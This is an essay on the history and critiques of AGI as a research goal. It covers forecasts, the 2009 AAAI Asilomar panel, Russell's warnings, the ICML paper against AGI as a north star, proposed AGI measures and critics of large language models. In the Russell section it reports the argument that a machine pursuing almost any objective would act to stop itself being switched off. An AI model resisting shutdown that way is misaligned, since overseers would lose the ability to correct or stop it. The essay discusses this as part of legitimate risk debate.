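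Armstrong then redid the analysis with people sorted by occupation. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Only 8% of the AGI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% of the others'. These percentages are based on small numbers. Muehlhauser adds that the collection leans heavily towards a few social circles, partly because people working for the institute now called MIRI assembled it. Still, the two groups did seem to disagree about how near AGI was, and the AGI researchers' dates resembled earlier predictions that had failed.

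This record is an equally good reason to ignore anyone who confidently says "twenty years" or "not for centuries", because the sceptics had no feedback on their predictions either. If the field had fully learned that lesson, it would have said that it did not know. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also found expert judgement on dates unreliable and called for more uncertainty in predictions of every kind.

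### Four reasons for working on something else

A common argument is that general intelligence offered no measurable next step, so even a researcher who wanted it might not have known what to work on. Andrew Ng, who worked on AI at Stanford, Google and then the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people.

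That isn't quite right, because people kept proposing steps. Some early researchers thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Chess is very easy to score, and programs improved for decades without becoming any more general. McCarthy complained that a newsletter printed the results of computer chess tournaments as if the players were people, without asking why a program had missed the right move. Lenat's Cyc project also set dated targets. According to Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, a hostile essay for Skeptic magazine, Cyc would hold 30–50% of common knowledge by 1994, start learning by reading for itself at about the same time, and know as much as a person by 2001. Lenat's main collaborator left in 1994 and said that people generally saw Cyc as a failure.

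Researchers could measure many steps, but nobody knew which of them led towards general intelligence. That is a strong reason not to stake a career on any one step, but a weaker reason not to discuss general intelligence, since a field that lacks a good measure could try to find one. Work on large language models eventually produced something close to such a measure. Developers track how well a model predicts text, and as prediction improved, so did a wide range of abilities that nobody had trained separately.

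The mainstream's second argument is that people solve hard problems by solving parts of them. Brooks's example of a serious effort is computer vision, which has had thousands of researchers over several decades, at least four major conferences a year, and half a dozen journals, one of which had published 2,080 articles by 2018. A small community that announced it would tackle all of intelligence at once could look naive by comparison.

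Whether solutions to parts of a problem add up to a solution of the whole depends on how people solve the parts. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system that used ordinary control engineering and outperformed human pilots. McCarthy pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway, which removed the part of the problem that called for intelligence. To land on a dirt strip that might have cows on it, a machine would need to see and judge, and nothing in the existing system was a start on that.

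Later events partly support both sides. Google researchers designed the transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, for translation, a narrow task by the AGI community's standards. That counts in favour of working on parts of the problem. But nobody built a general system by combining narrow ones, such as a translator and a chess program. Building one took people who were willing to train a single network on nearly everything, and some of them were openly pursuing AGI.

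A third argument is about the quality of the AGI community's own work. Besides counting the papers in its journal, Brooks looked at two organisations that the press often cited. One was an institute near San Francisco that works on the mathematics of making AGI safe. He counted 93 publications and talks from it since 2001, of which 36 were only predictions of when AGI would arrive, and he found no application that anyone else had used. The other was a company in Eastern Europe that promised AGI within ten years. It planned to build a single algorithm that would learn everything from its surroundings and a teacher. Brooks noted that Turing had proposed this in 1948, with more suggestions about how to do it.

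If Brooks is right about those groups, reviewers had good grounds for turning down work like theirs. But his sample is unfair, because he judged AGI research by the people who used the label for their journal, conference or publicity. DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI, and by 2018 its program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players in public matches. Brooks mentions AlphaGo's success in the same essay but doesn't count it as AGI research. Counting ambitious people with results as mainstream will always make the remaining AGI community look unproductive. We also can't learn much from the poor results of a group that never had the money to build large systems.

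Finally, researchers argued that speculation misleads the public. The Life article is a good historical example, and Ng made a modern version of the argument in an interview that Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reproduces. He compared trying to stop AI from turning evil with tackling overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and overcrowd it, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was helping to whitewash the more serious problem of job losses. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that hypothetical disasters draw public debate away from real ones.

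Ng's comparison was about how far off human-level AI was and whether work on its dangers could be useful yet. He never said that human-level AI was impossible, and in the same interview he expected computers to become creative "some day". He thought that might take hundreds of years, but AI was helping to prove famous conjectures 11 years later, so his guess was much too long. He may have been right that in 2015 few people knew how to do useful work on the dangers. But people can only learn how by trying, and students are less likely to try if a well-known researcher compares the subject to crowding on Mars. It is also hard to show that speculation did the harm he described, since the public can worry about both jobs and control of AI. False reassurance can mislead people too.

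### The panel at Asilomar

Ng had already taken part in the mainstream's most formal attempt to deal with these questions, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which the president of AAAI set up in 2008. Its 25 members included the chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, as well as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun, Oren Etzioni and Margaret Boden, so it clearly represented the AI establishment. Goertzel, Wang, Legg and Kurzweil were not members, but David Waltz was. He is one of only two people Muehlhauser found who had published a forecast of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, so at least one member had not avoided the subject.

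The AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that reach human-level abilities or surpass them in various ways. It also asked for a response to fears that people might lose control of such machines. The instructions mention Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, and the writings of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had popularised the singularity. After months of discussion by email and telephone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

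Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that discussed these matters suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and it wanted to turn attention to shorter-term challenges. Yet the panel agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

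All this concerned radical outcomes. Horvitz and Selman reported no finding on whether AGI is possible, and the panel's instructions treated human-level ability as a prospect worth discussing, so the panel doesn't show that the field denied AGI. It also seems never to have answered the question about timing. The AAAI's page lists a group on "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the corresponding group in the chairs' report covers shorter-term challenges and gives no dates.

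This mostly counts as a hearing. A professional society that wanted to shut out the subject would hardly have put 25 prominent people to work on it, had them review what had been written on an intelligence explosion, and published a call for more research. In 2009 this was unusual attention for an idea that many scientists associated with science fiction.

The hearing was poor in some respects, though. The panel did not include the best-known advocates of the case it was judging. Horvitz and Selman also gave almost no reasons for the scepticism. They proposed telling the public why scientists were comfortable, but did not set out the reasons themselves, so an opponent had nothing specific to answer. They did mention that AI scientists found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion was near, but it is little evidence about what would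 happen once machines could do AI research. The plan to reassure people also fits poorly with the call for research. If some members thought that nobody had properly defined an intelligence explosion, the panel was not in a strong position to tell the public how unlikely one was.

The pressure to reassure probably came from outside, and the panel was partly answering Kurzweil. Horvitz and Selman wrote that some members saw urgency among non-experts, and they gave Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film as examples.

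Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the report in a book on the singularity, with two replies. Vinge picked out points he especially agreed with, including the value of better tools for people and machines to work together. But Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, read the report as reflecting the field's disappointment at not having had a breakthrough, and warned that "simply dismissing such scenarios" could be a historic mistake. He also named deep learning, then still a niche, as a promising direction. According to the reprint, the panel had still not issued its final report.

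### Russell's complaint

Stuart Russell, who was not on the panel, became the best-known critic of how the field answered such warnings. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he accused colleagues of "various forms of denial". He had heard researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and that no machine will kill millions of people because none ever has. The most common reply was that we could always switch the machine off. Russell answered that a machine pursuing almost any objective would have a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the objective if it is off.

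He replied to Ng that when to start work on a danger depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Companies were already spending heavily on making AI more capable, which he likened to preparing to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

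The asteroid analogy rebuts the argument that the danger is too distant to worry about. It doesn't fully rebut Ng's claim that he had no idea how to work on the problem productively, since astronomers know what an asteroid is and roughly how to deflect one. But Ng kept answering a claim that Russell wasn't making, that machines would become sentient or evil. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a powerful system would be dangerous if its designers gave it the wrong objective, even without a malevolent consciousness. They were replying to Etzioni, another member of the AAAI panel, who had used a poll of AI researchers to argue that experts weren't worried.

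Russell overreached in his criticism of a 2016 report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford. The report said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell called this the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly declared human-level or superhuman AI impossible, and he suspected tribalism. The sentence is careless and, according to Russell, came without evidence. But it is about a race of superhuman robots, and someone could believe it and still expect a machine with ordinary human abilities. If Russell is right that nobody in the field had said such a thing before, that supports the mainstream's case, because it means that for sixty years serious researchers had doubted predictions about when such AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be without publicly denying that it was possible.

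By late 2026, some of the panel's judgements have held up better than others. AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research, so machines that help to design better machines are no longer science fiction. There has been no intelligence explosion and no large-scale loss of control. Since the panel attached no dates or probabilities to its doubts, events can't strictly refute them. Its call for research on verifying complex systems and its warning that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to make more capable malware both look wise.

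The reassurance has held up worst, because nobody could now tell the public that scientists as a group feel comfortable. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (quoted in Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*). Russell had by then been arguing this for almost a decade, and in February 2026 he was still warning that the race between companies could end in human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Many researchers still disagree with him.

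## The objection that AGI is the wrong goal

Some researchers think the field should aim at something other than AGI, whether general-purpose machines are two years away or impossible. Sixteen of them made the fullest case for this view at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) objected to making AGI the single goal that guides the whole field. They declined to define AGI because the lack of an agreed definition was one of their complaints. Most researchers who answered the survey behind the AAAI's 2025 report also gave AGI lower priority than keeping AI's risks acceptable.

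### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose bad goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

People fall for the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and assume that they share a goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told Donald Trump at the White House that AGI was coming "very, very soon". In an interview for *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen and chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, wondered what people thought he was talking about. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the agreement that OpenAI reportedly signed with Microsoft defines it as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

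They use the phrase "supercharging bad science" to describe what vague concepts do to experiments. In 2022 a research team reported that its model could link specific objects with their more general visual context, and offered this as evidence of "imagination". No experiment can refute that claim unless someone first says what would count as imagination. Vague goals also make it easy for researchers to find a pattern while exploring data and then present it as the hypothesis they had meant to test.

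Researchers "presume value-neutrality" when they treat a choice about what matters as a technical question. The critics' example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, which scores a machine on its average performance across every task a computer could in principle handle. Any such score requires a decision about how much each task counts, which the critics regard as partly social and ethical. Blili-Hamelin made this point earlier in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which sorts definitions of AGI by the political and ethical assumptions behind them.

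In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has little merit. For example, researchers chase the top score on a popular benchmark because it brings them money and reputation, even though benchmark scores poorly predict how a system performs in real use. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but nobody can say what those conditions are for a system advertised as able to act in any environment.

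The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving most of the people AI will affect out of the choice of goals. For example, two companies apparently settled the $100 billion definition between themselves. Academics are excluded too, because even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power that companies use.

All six problems are real, but it is much less clear whether AGI makes them worse. The paper's best-known example of exclusion, photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, was a failure of narrow AI. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI, but that AGI's vagueness aggravates them. To show that it does, somebody would have to compare papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, and see whether the first group had weaker experiments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples and reasoning,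 but no such comparison.

### What they would put in its place

They make three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals in highly specific terms. The field should pursue many goals in many ways, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly instead of investing most of it in AGI. And more people should help set the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label data.

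The second recommendation ought to please the AGI community. To show what a goal lottery can do, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the decades in which the field neglected neural networks, partly because gatekeepers disfavoured unpopular research, while industry went all in on expert systems. This is very close to what Wang and Goertzel said about their own treatment. A field that had followed the advice in 2005 would have kept some money for general intelligence. Twenty years later the same advice counts against AGI, because AGI has become the favourite. (Some AGI researchers make a similar complaint about large language models crowding out other methods.)

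The first recommendation causes its proponents some trouble because the overarching goal they suggest, if the field must have one, is "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI and just as open to dispute. They reply that there are well-established ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods work for a hearing aid or a tutoring program, but they don't provide a way to choose between the two.

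### Whether the word means anything

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) had raised the problem of definition a year earlier in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay for the journal Science. She argued that AI researchers hotly dispute what AGI means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all", while companies and governments make large decisions based on it. Early enthusiasts expected machines to take over all human activities, but researchers narrowed the definition to "cognitive" tasks after learning that it is easier to build a machine that wins at chess than one that folds laundry. The narrower definition leaves out much of the work in Nilsson's employment test, which includes jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper.

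Mitchell also doubts that the narrower goal is coherent. She writes that most cognitive scientists would see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly suited to a particular way of life, rather than a quantity that can be turned up and down on a single scale. Many also doubt that the cognitive part can be separated from the body, the emotions and the society that a person grows up in. If they are right, a machine could outdo people at many tasks and still not have "more" of the intelligence that people have. But this is an objection to one theory of intelligence, and someone who only wants a machine that can do the tasks doesn't need such a theory.

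Several groups have tried to answer the complaint by making AGI measurable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine existing definitions and concluded that a good one should depend on what a system can do, not on how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it. They then drew up a grid that classifies systems by breadth (narrow or general) and performance. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. They placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals one step below Competent, as "Emerging AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized the grid for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of generality instead.

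The grid came without a set of tests, so its placings were approximate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a numerical score. It defines AGI as a machine whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It divides these skills into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. The abilities come from a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

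Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus co-wrote the paper, though Bengio warns that AGI may be close and dangerous and Marcus ridicules the bet that it is close. They evidently agree on what AGI means, at least for the purposes of the paper.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) calls the score a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist, so that speed counts for as much as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues had largely conceded this. They write that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten results along with the total.

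Google DeepMind researchers made another attempt in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which also lists ten abilities, but a different ten. Social cognition and attention are listed as separate abilities, while speed is measured apart from the ten. Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A program that knows as much law as an average lawyer would beat nearly everyone in that sample, but it would only match the median on the 2023 grid, because Morris and colleagues compare machines with people who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, open by saying that there is still "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI.

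The critics are therefore right that there is no agreed measure. Measurement is still possible, though, since each of these proposals is specific enough for Reynolds or Kasirzadeh to find fault with it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) objects instead that AI researchers argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who had spent decades testing it in people. Hendrycks's team did consult them, and one of its members is a psychologist who helped develop the model behind the score.

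### Whether it needs to mean anything exact

When Legg suggested the phrase to Goertzel, he didn't feel it needed a clear definition. He later said he was thinking of "a field of study, rather than an artifact". He has since helped write both of DeepMind's proposals for measuring AGI, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defends a loose definition for some purposes. If intelligence lies on a continuum, researchers don't need to fix the point at which AGI begins, and an intuitive description is enough for discussing what might come after it.

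Other sciences work this way too. Biologists study life without an agreed definition of it, and astrobiologists look for it on other planets. Doctors pursue health, which is partly a value judgement. Mitchell herself suggests that a science of AI might resemble astrobiology, because both try to make predictions about something nobody has seen. She wants theories based on general principles, and she doesn't ask researchers to stop their work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues likewise accept that privacy and fairness are useful ideas even though people will always dispute them.

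However, medical researchers pursue health by testing particular drugs against particular diseases, and they can fail. A loose goal does little harm if the people pursuing it also have exact ones. Much AGI research meets this condition, because developers constantly measure how well their models predict text, write programs or solve problems. AGI is unusual in how much people have staked on the loose goal itself. In 2025 OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion to build computing capacity, and nobody has announced one of that size to look for life on other planets. The vagueness of Legg's term was harmless in the title of a book, but investors and governments have more reason to ask what they are paying for.

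### Objections to the people who want it

Some critics are less concerned with how AGI is defined than with why people believe in it. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) lists what a conspiracy theory needs: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. He thinks AGI has almost all of these. His main evidence is that believers persist after disappointments. When GPT-5 fell short of expectations in the summer of 2025, they predicted later dates for AGI and kept believing in it.

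This example is weaker than it looks. Someone who expects AGI in 2027, sees a disappointing model and changes the date to 2030 has responded to evidence. Changing the date would be a sign of a closed mind only if no result could ever shake the belief. The sixty-year record of failed forecasts would have been a stronger example for Heaven to use. He also counts GPT-5's shortcomings as evidence against AGI while arguing that AGI is too slippery for anyone to debunk, and those two positions are hard to reconcile.

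*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the stronger part of this argument without the insult. It describes "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, whereas the promises of ordinary hype have to be met fairly soon. Because nobody can check deep hype in the present, attention and investment continue. This description fits much of what company leaders have said about AGI. It doesn't fit Son's promise of AGI within Trump's term, which has a deadline of January 2029, although Son would still need to say what would count as keeping it.

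Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to where the goal of AGI came from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, their 2024 paper traces the values behind much of the drive for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that the same discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement. They say this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the people building them talk of safety and benefiting humanity.

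They are right that the AGI community had close ties to some of these movements. Goertzel worked for the Singularity Institute, and MIT Technology Review reports that one of the institute's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced an early investor to DeepMind. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will almost certainly be a catastrophe, yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited him with doing more to accelerate it than anyone else. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says more generally that those who warn most loudly of AGI's existential risks have done as much as anybody to speed up the industry.

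But the origin of an idea is poor evidence about its merits. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statistics the idea of correlation, and critics of AI still use statistics. McCarthy and Minsky proposed the goal of general machine intelligence in 1955, before most of the movements in the acronym existed. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper for another institute, includes Gebru and Torres's caveat that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want governments to ban it, so you can't infer from it what someone wants done. Torres thinks the two camps have nearly the same vision of the future. That may be so, but they disagree about whether to pursue AGI, which is the question here.

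The part of the argument about power doesn't depend on this history. If a handful of companies are building machines that could do most people's work, it is reasonable to ask who agreed to that.

### What the results of 2026 change

People who call AGI an empty goal may mean that the term has no agreed threshold, or that those who pursue it are chasing a fantasy. Recent results have very different implications for these two claims.

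Researchers do not agree on what counts as AGI. In 2026, two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argued in Nature that generally intelligent machines already exist "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. At about the same time, Burnell and colleagues wrote that researchers could not yet say how far away AGI was. Both groups could look at the same systems, so much of their disagreement must be about what the term means. This problem grows as machines improve, because more of them meet some definitions of AGI but not others.

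The charge that AGI is a fantasy has held up badly. Heaven called a machine that can do it all "a dream, unmoored from reality", and denied that intelligence is something you can get more of with the right data and computing power. Yet developers had been using more data and computing power to build broadly more capable systems for years. Little more than a year after the GPT-5 disappointment, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. This doesn't prove that intelligence is a single quantity, and programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can check so much of the work. But the goal is not empty, because people who set out to build general machines have built systems that do a wide range of difficult work.

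None of this settles whether AGI is a good goal. Who controls a system and whom it serves matter more as the system becomes more capable, so the success of AGI research makes that part of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' case more urgent. That success also doesn't show whether the field would have done as well, or better, by spending the same money on many specific goals.

### Is the objection closed-minded?

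The ICML paper does well on one of the four conditions for an open-minded field, giving reasons that others can answer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues set out the opposing view, that better definitions would avoid the traps, and name *Levels of AGI* as an example of how this might work. They admit that they "cannot rule out" success. Blili-Hamelin also told Hendrix it was surprising how many accounts of AGI were "incredibly thoughtful". ICML gave both sides a hearing by publishing *Levels of AGI* in 2024 and the attack on the goal a year later.

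One of their replies is harder to answer. They say that AGI's cultural associations will encourage unscientific thinking "no matter how well or poorly defined" it is. If so, no definition could satisfy them. They could fix this by saying what would change their minds, such as evidence that readers given a precise definition of AGI no longer draw inflated conclusions from it.

The sixteen authors only partly meet the condition of holding AGI to the same standard as other research. They criticise sloppy methods throughout machine learning, not just in work on AGI. But they ask AGI's supporters to be more specific about their goal than they are about their own alternative.

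Heaven's comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory is the most likely to discourage people from hearing AGI researchers out. People usually ask why a conspiracy theorist believes something instead of weighing the arguments, and a reader who accepts the comparison has an excuse to treat AGI researchers the same way. Heaven doesn't quite do this himself, though readers who saw only the headline wouldn't know that. He writes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy theory and that he isn't dismissing the field's often jaw-dropping results. He interviewed Goertzel at length. He also put the charge that belief in AGI rests on faith to David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who thinks AGI may be about five years away, and printed Krueger's answer that this was "completely backwards" and that the sceptics were the ones denying the obvious.

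Mitchell quotes a remark from a prominent researcher that is worse, because it offers no argument to answer. The researcher called the whole concept of AGI unscientific and wrote that "people should be embarrassed to even use the term". Nilsson described the same pressure in 1995, when colleagues worried about the field's respectability. This pressure can't do much to OpenAI or DeepMind, which have their own money and staff. A doctoral student who wants to work on general intelligence at a university has more reason to take it seriously, because they need a supervisor and referees.

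## Newer charges of closed-mindedness, from both sides

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets this as a claim about history, not a report that Astra had passed a test for AGI. But according to Rakt (2026), in *L’intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique*, Brockman also said he personally thought the company had built AGI. Nineteen years earlier, Google's director of research had joked about AGI by entering it in a calendar under 2030.

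Ambitions like these have changed the complaints about closed minds. Some researchers say that training ever larger LLMs is now the only route to AGI the field takes seriously. Other people, many of them outside the field, say that anyone who still doubts that AGI is near is ignoring the evidence. Gary Marcus makes the first complaint and is often a target of the second.

### Four objections to the LLM route

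François Chollet, who wrote the widely used deep-learning library Keras, thinks AI researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. A program can score well on a task because its builders gave it enormous amounts of practice, and the score is then poor evidence of how it would handle something new. He therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. His foundation, ARC Prize, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

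Chollet thinks an LLM mostly stores patterns from its training data and reapplies them, so it does best on problems that resemble ones it has seen. For new problems, he would use a neural network to guide a search through possible programs until one fits the few examples available. In 2025 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started a company, Ndea, to build such a system. His most quoted complaint, from 2024, is that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He argued that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their best work, and that LLMs had drawn attention and money away from everything else. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived the complaint in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

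Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs. He explained the move at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He thinks LLMs are a dead end because language is much easier to predict than the physical world. In Seoul that October, he pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He accepted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics.

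LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as a large LLM's training text. In November 2026 he was still arguing that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Bytes are a crude measure, since much of what the eyes take in is repetitive. The leading models also now learn from images as well as text. LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which learns an abstract summary of a scene and predicts how that summary will change after an action. It can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

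Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which supporters of scaling love, argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton, however, thinks this lesson counts against LLMs. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, it has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens can show it that it was wrong, and it stops learning once people start using it. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience.

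Marcus wants hybrids of neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, and symbolic programs, which store facts and apply explicit rules. He thinks networks alone become unreliable when a case differs from their training data. In 2023, replying to Shane Legg's view that AGI was not far off, Marcus wrote that what makes intelligence general is "the ability to cope with new things", and that current AI fell short in precisely this ability. One of his examples, which people could check, was that a person can learn the rules of chess from a little instruction but LLMs couldn't stick to explicit rules.

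These critics don't agree on what should replace LLMs. Marcus wants to build in the kind of symbolic machinery that Sutton warned against in his essay. Chollet searches for programs, while LeCun wants networks that learn from video and other sensory data. A funder who accepted all their criticisms would still not know whom to fund. This disagreement helps explain why the critics haven't united behind a single alternative, though it doesn't justify funding only LLMs.

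### How one method took over

Koch and Peterson (2024) had no rival programme of their own, so their criticism in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* is harder to discount than complaints from people with rival programmes. The two sociologists interviewed people in universities, companies and government, and estimated how much AI researchers published on each of the main machine-learning techniques between 1993 and 2018.

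They trace the problem to benchmarks, shared sets of test data on which programs compete for the best score. After the AI winter of the late 1980s, American defence officials used benchmarks to make the field show measurable progress. Researchers no longer had to agree on a theory of intelligence, because anyone could see whose program made fewer errors. Papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from very little data could look good. Tables showing only accuracy largely replaced those plots.

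Several kinds of method competed on fairly equal terms until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a huge margin. It had nearly the same design as a network LeCun had built in 1989, but its builders made it far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and trained it on graphics cards. Publications on neural networks increased rapidly from the next year, while those on the other methods stayed flat and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field.

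Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture". Researchers who need a record score to publish in a top venue are safest making small changes to the method that already holds the record. Companies like scaling because it is also safe. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power may bring smaller and smaller gains, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Companies also had the money to scale. The US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks are so hard to understand that researchers have little except benchmarks to judge them by, which makes both the networks and the benchmarks harder to displace.

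This is good evidence that the field narrowed, but weaker evidence that it became closed-minded. Publication counts would be flat if incentives had kept people away from good alternatives, but also if the alternatives were worse. Koch and Peterson themselves say that the other methods couldn't use graphics cards and large datasets as fully. Their figures also stop in 2018, before LLMs became dominant. The monoculture they document is deep learning as a whole, which includes LeCun's world models.

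LeCun used to defend it, too. In 2017 two researchers accepting an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody had a theory of why it worked. LeCun replied angrily that preferring weaker methods because you can prove things about them is like "looking for your lost car keys under the street light". The LLM laboratories could now give much the same reply to his criticism of them.

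Koch and Peterson also concede, as few critics of LLMs would, that perhaps the best argument for the monoculture is that it "is moving us closer to the field's original theoretical dream of general AI". If they are right, the demand for measurable results that the AGI community blamed for narrow AI eventually helped to produce more general systems. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* similarly says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

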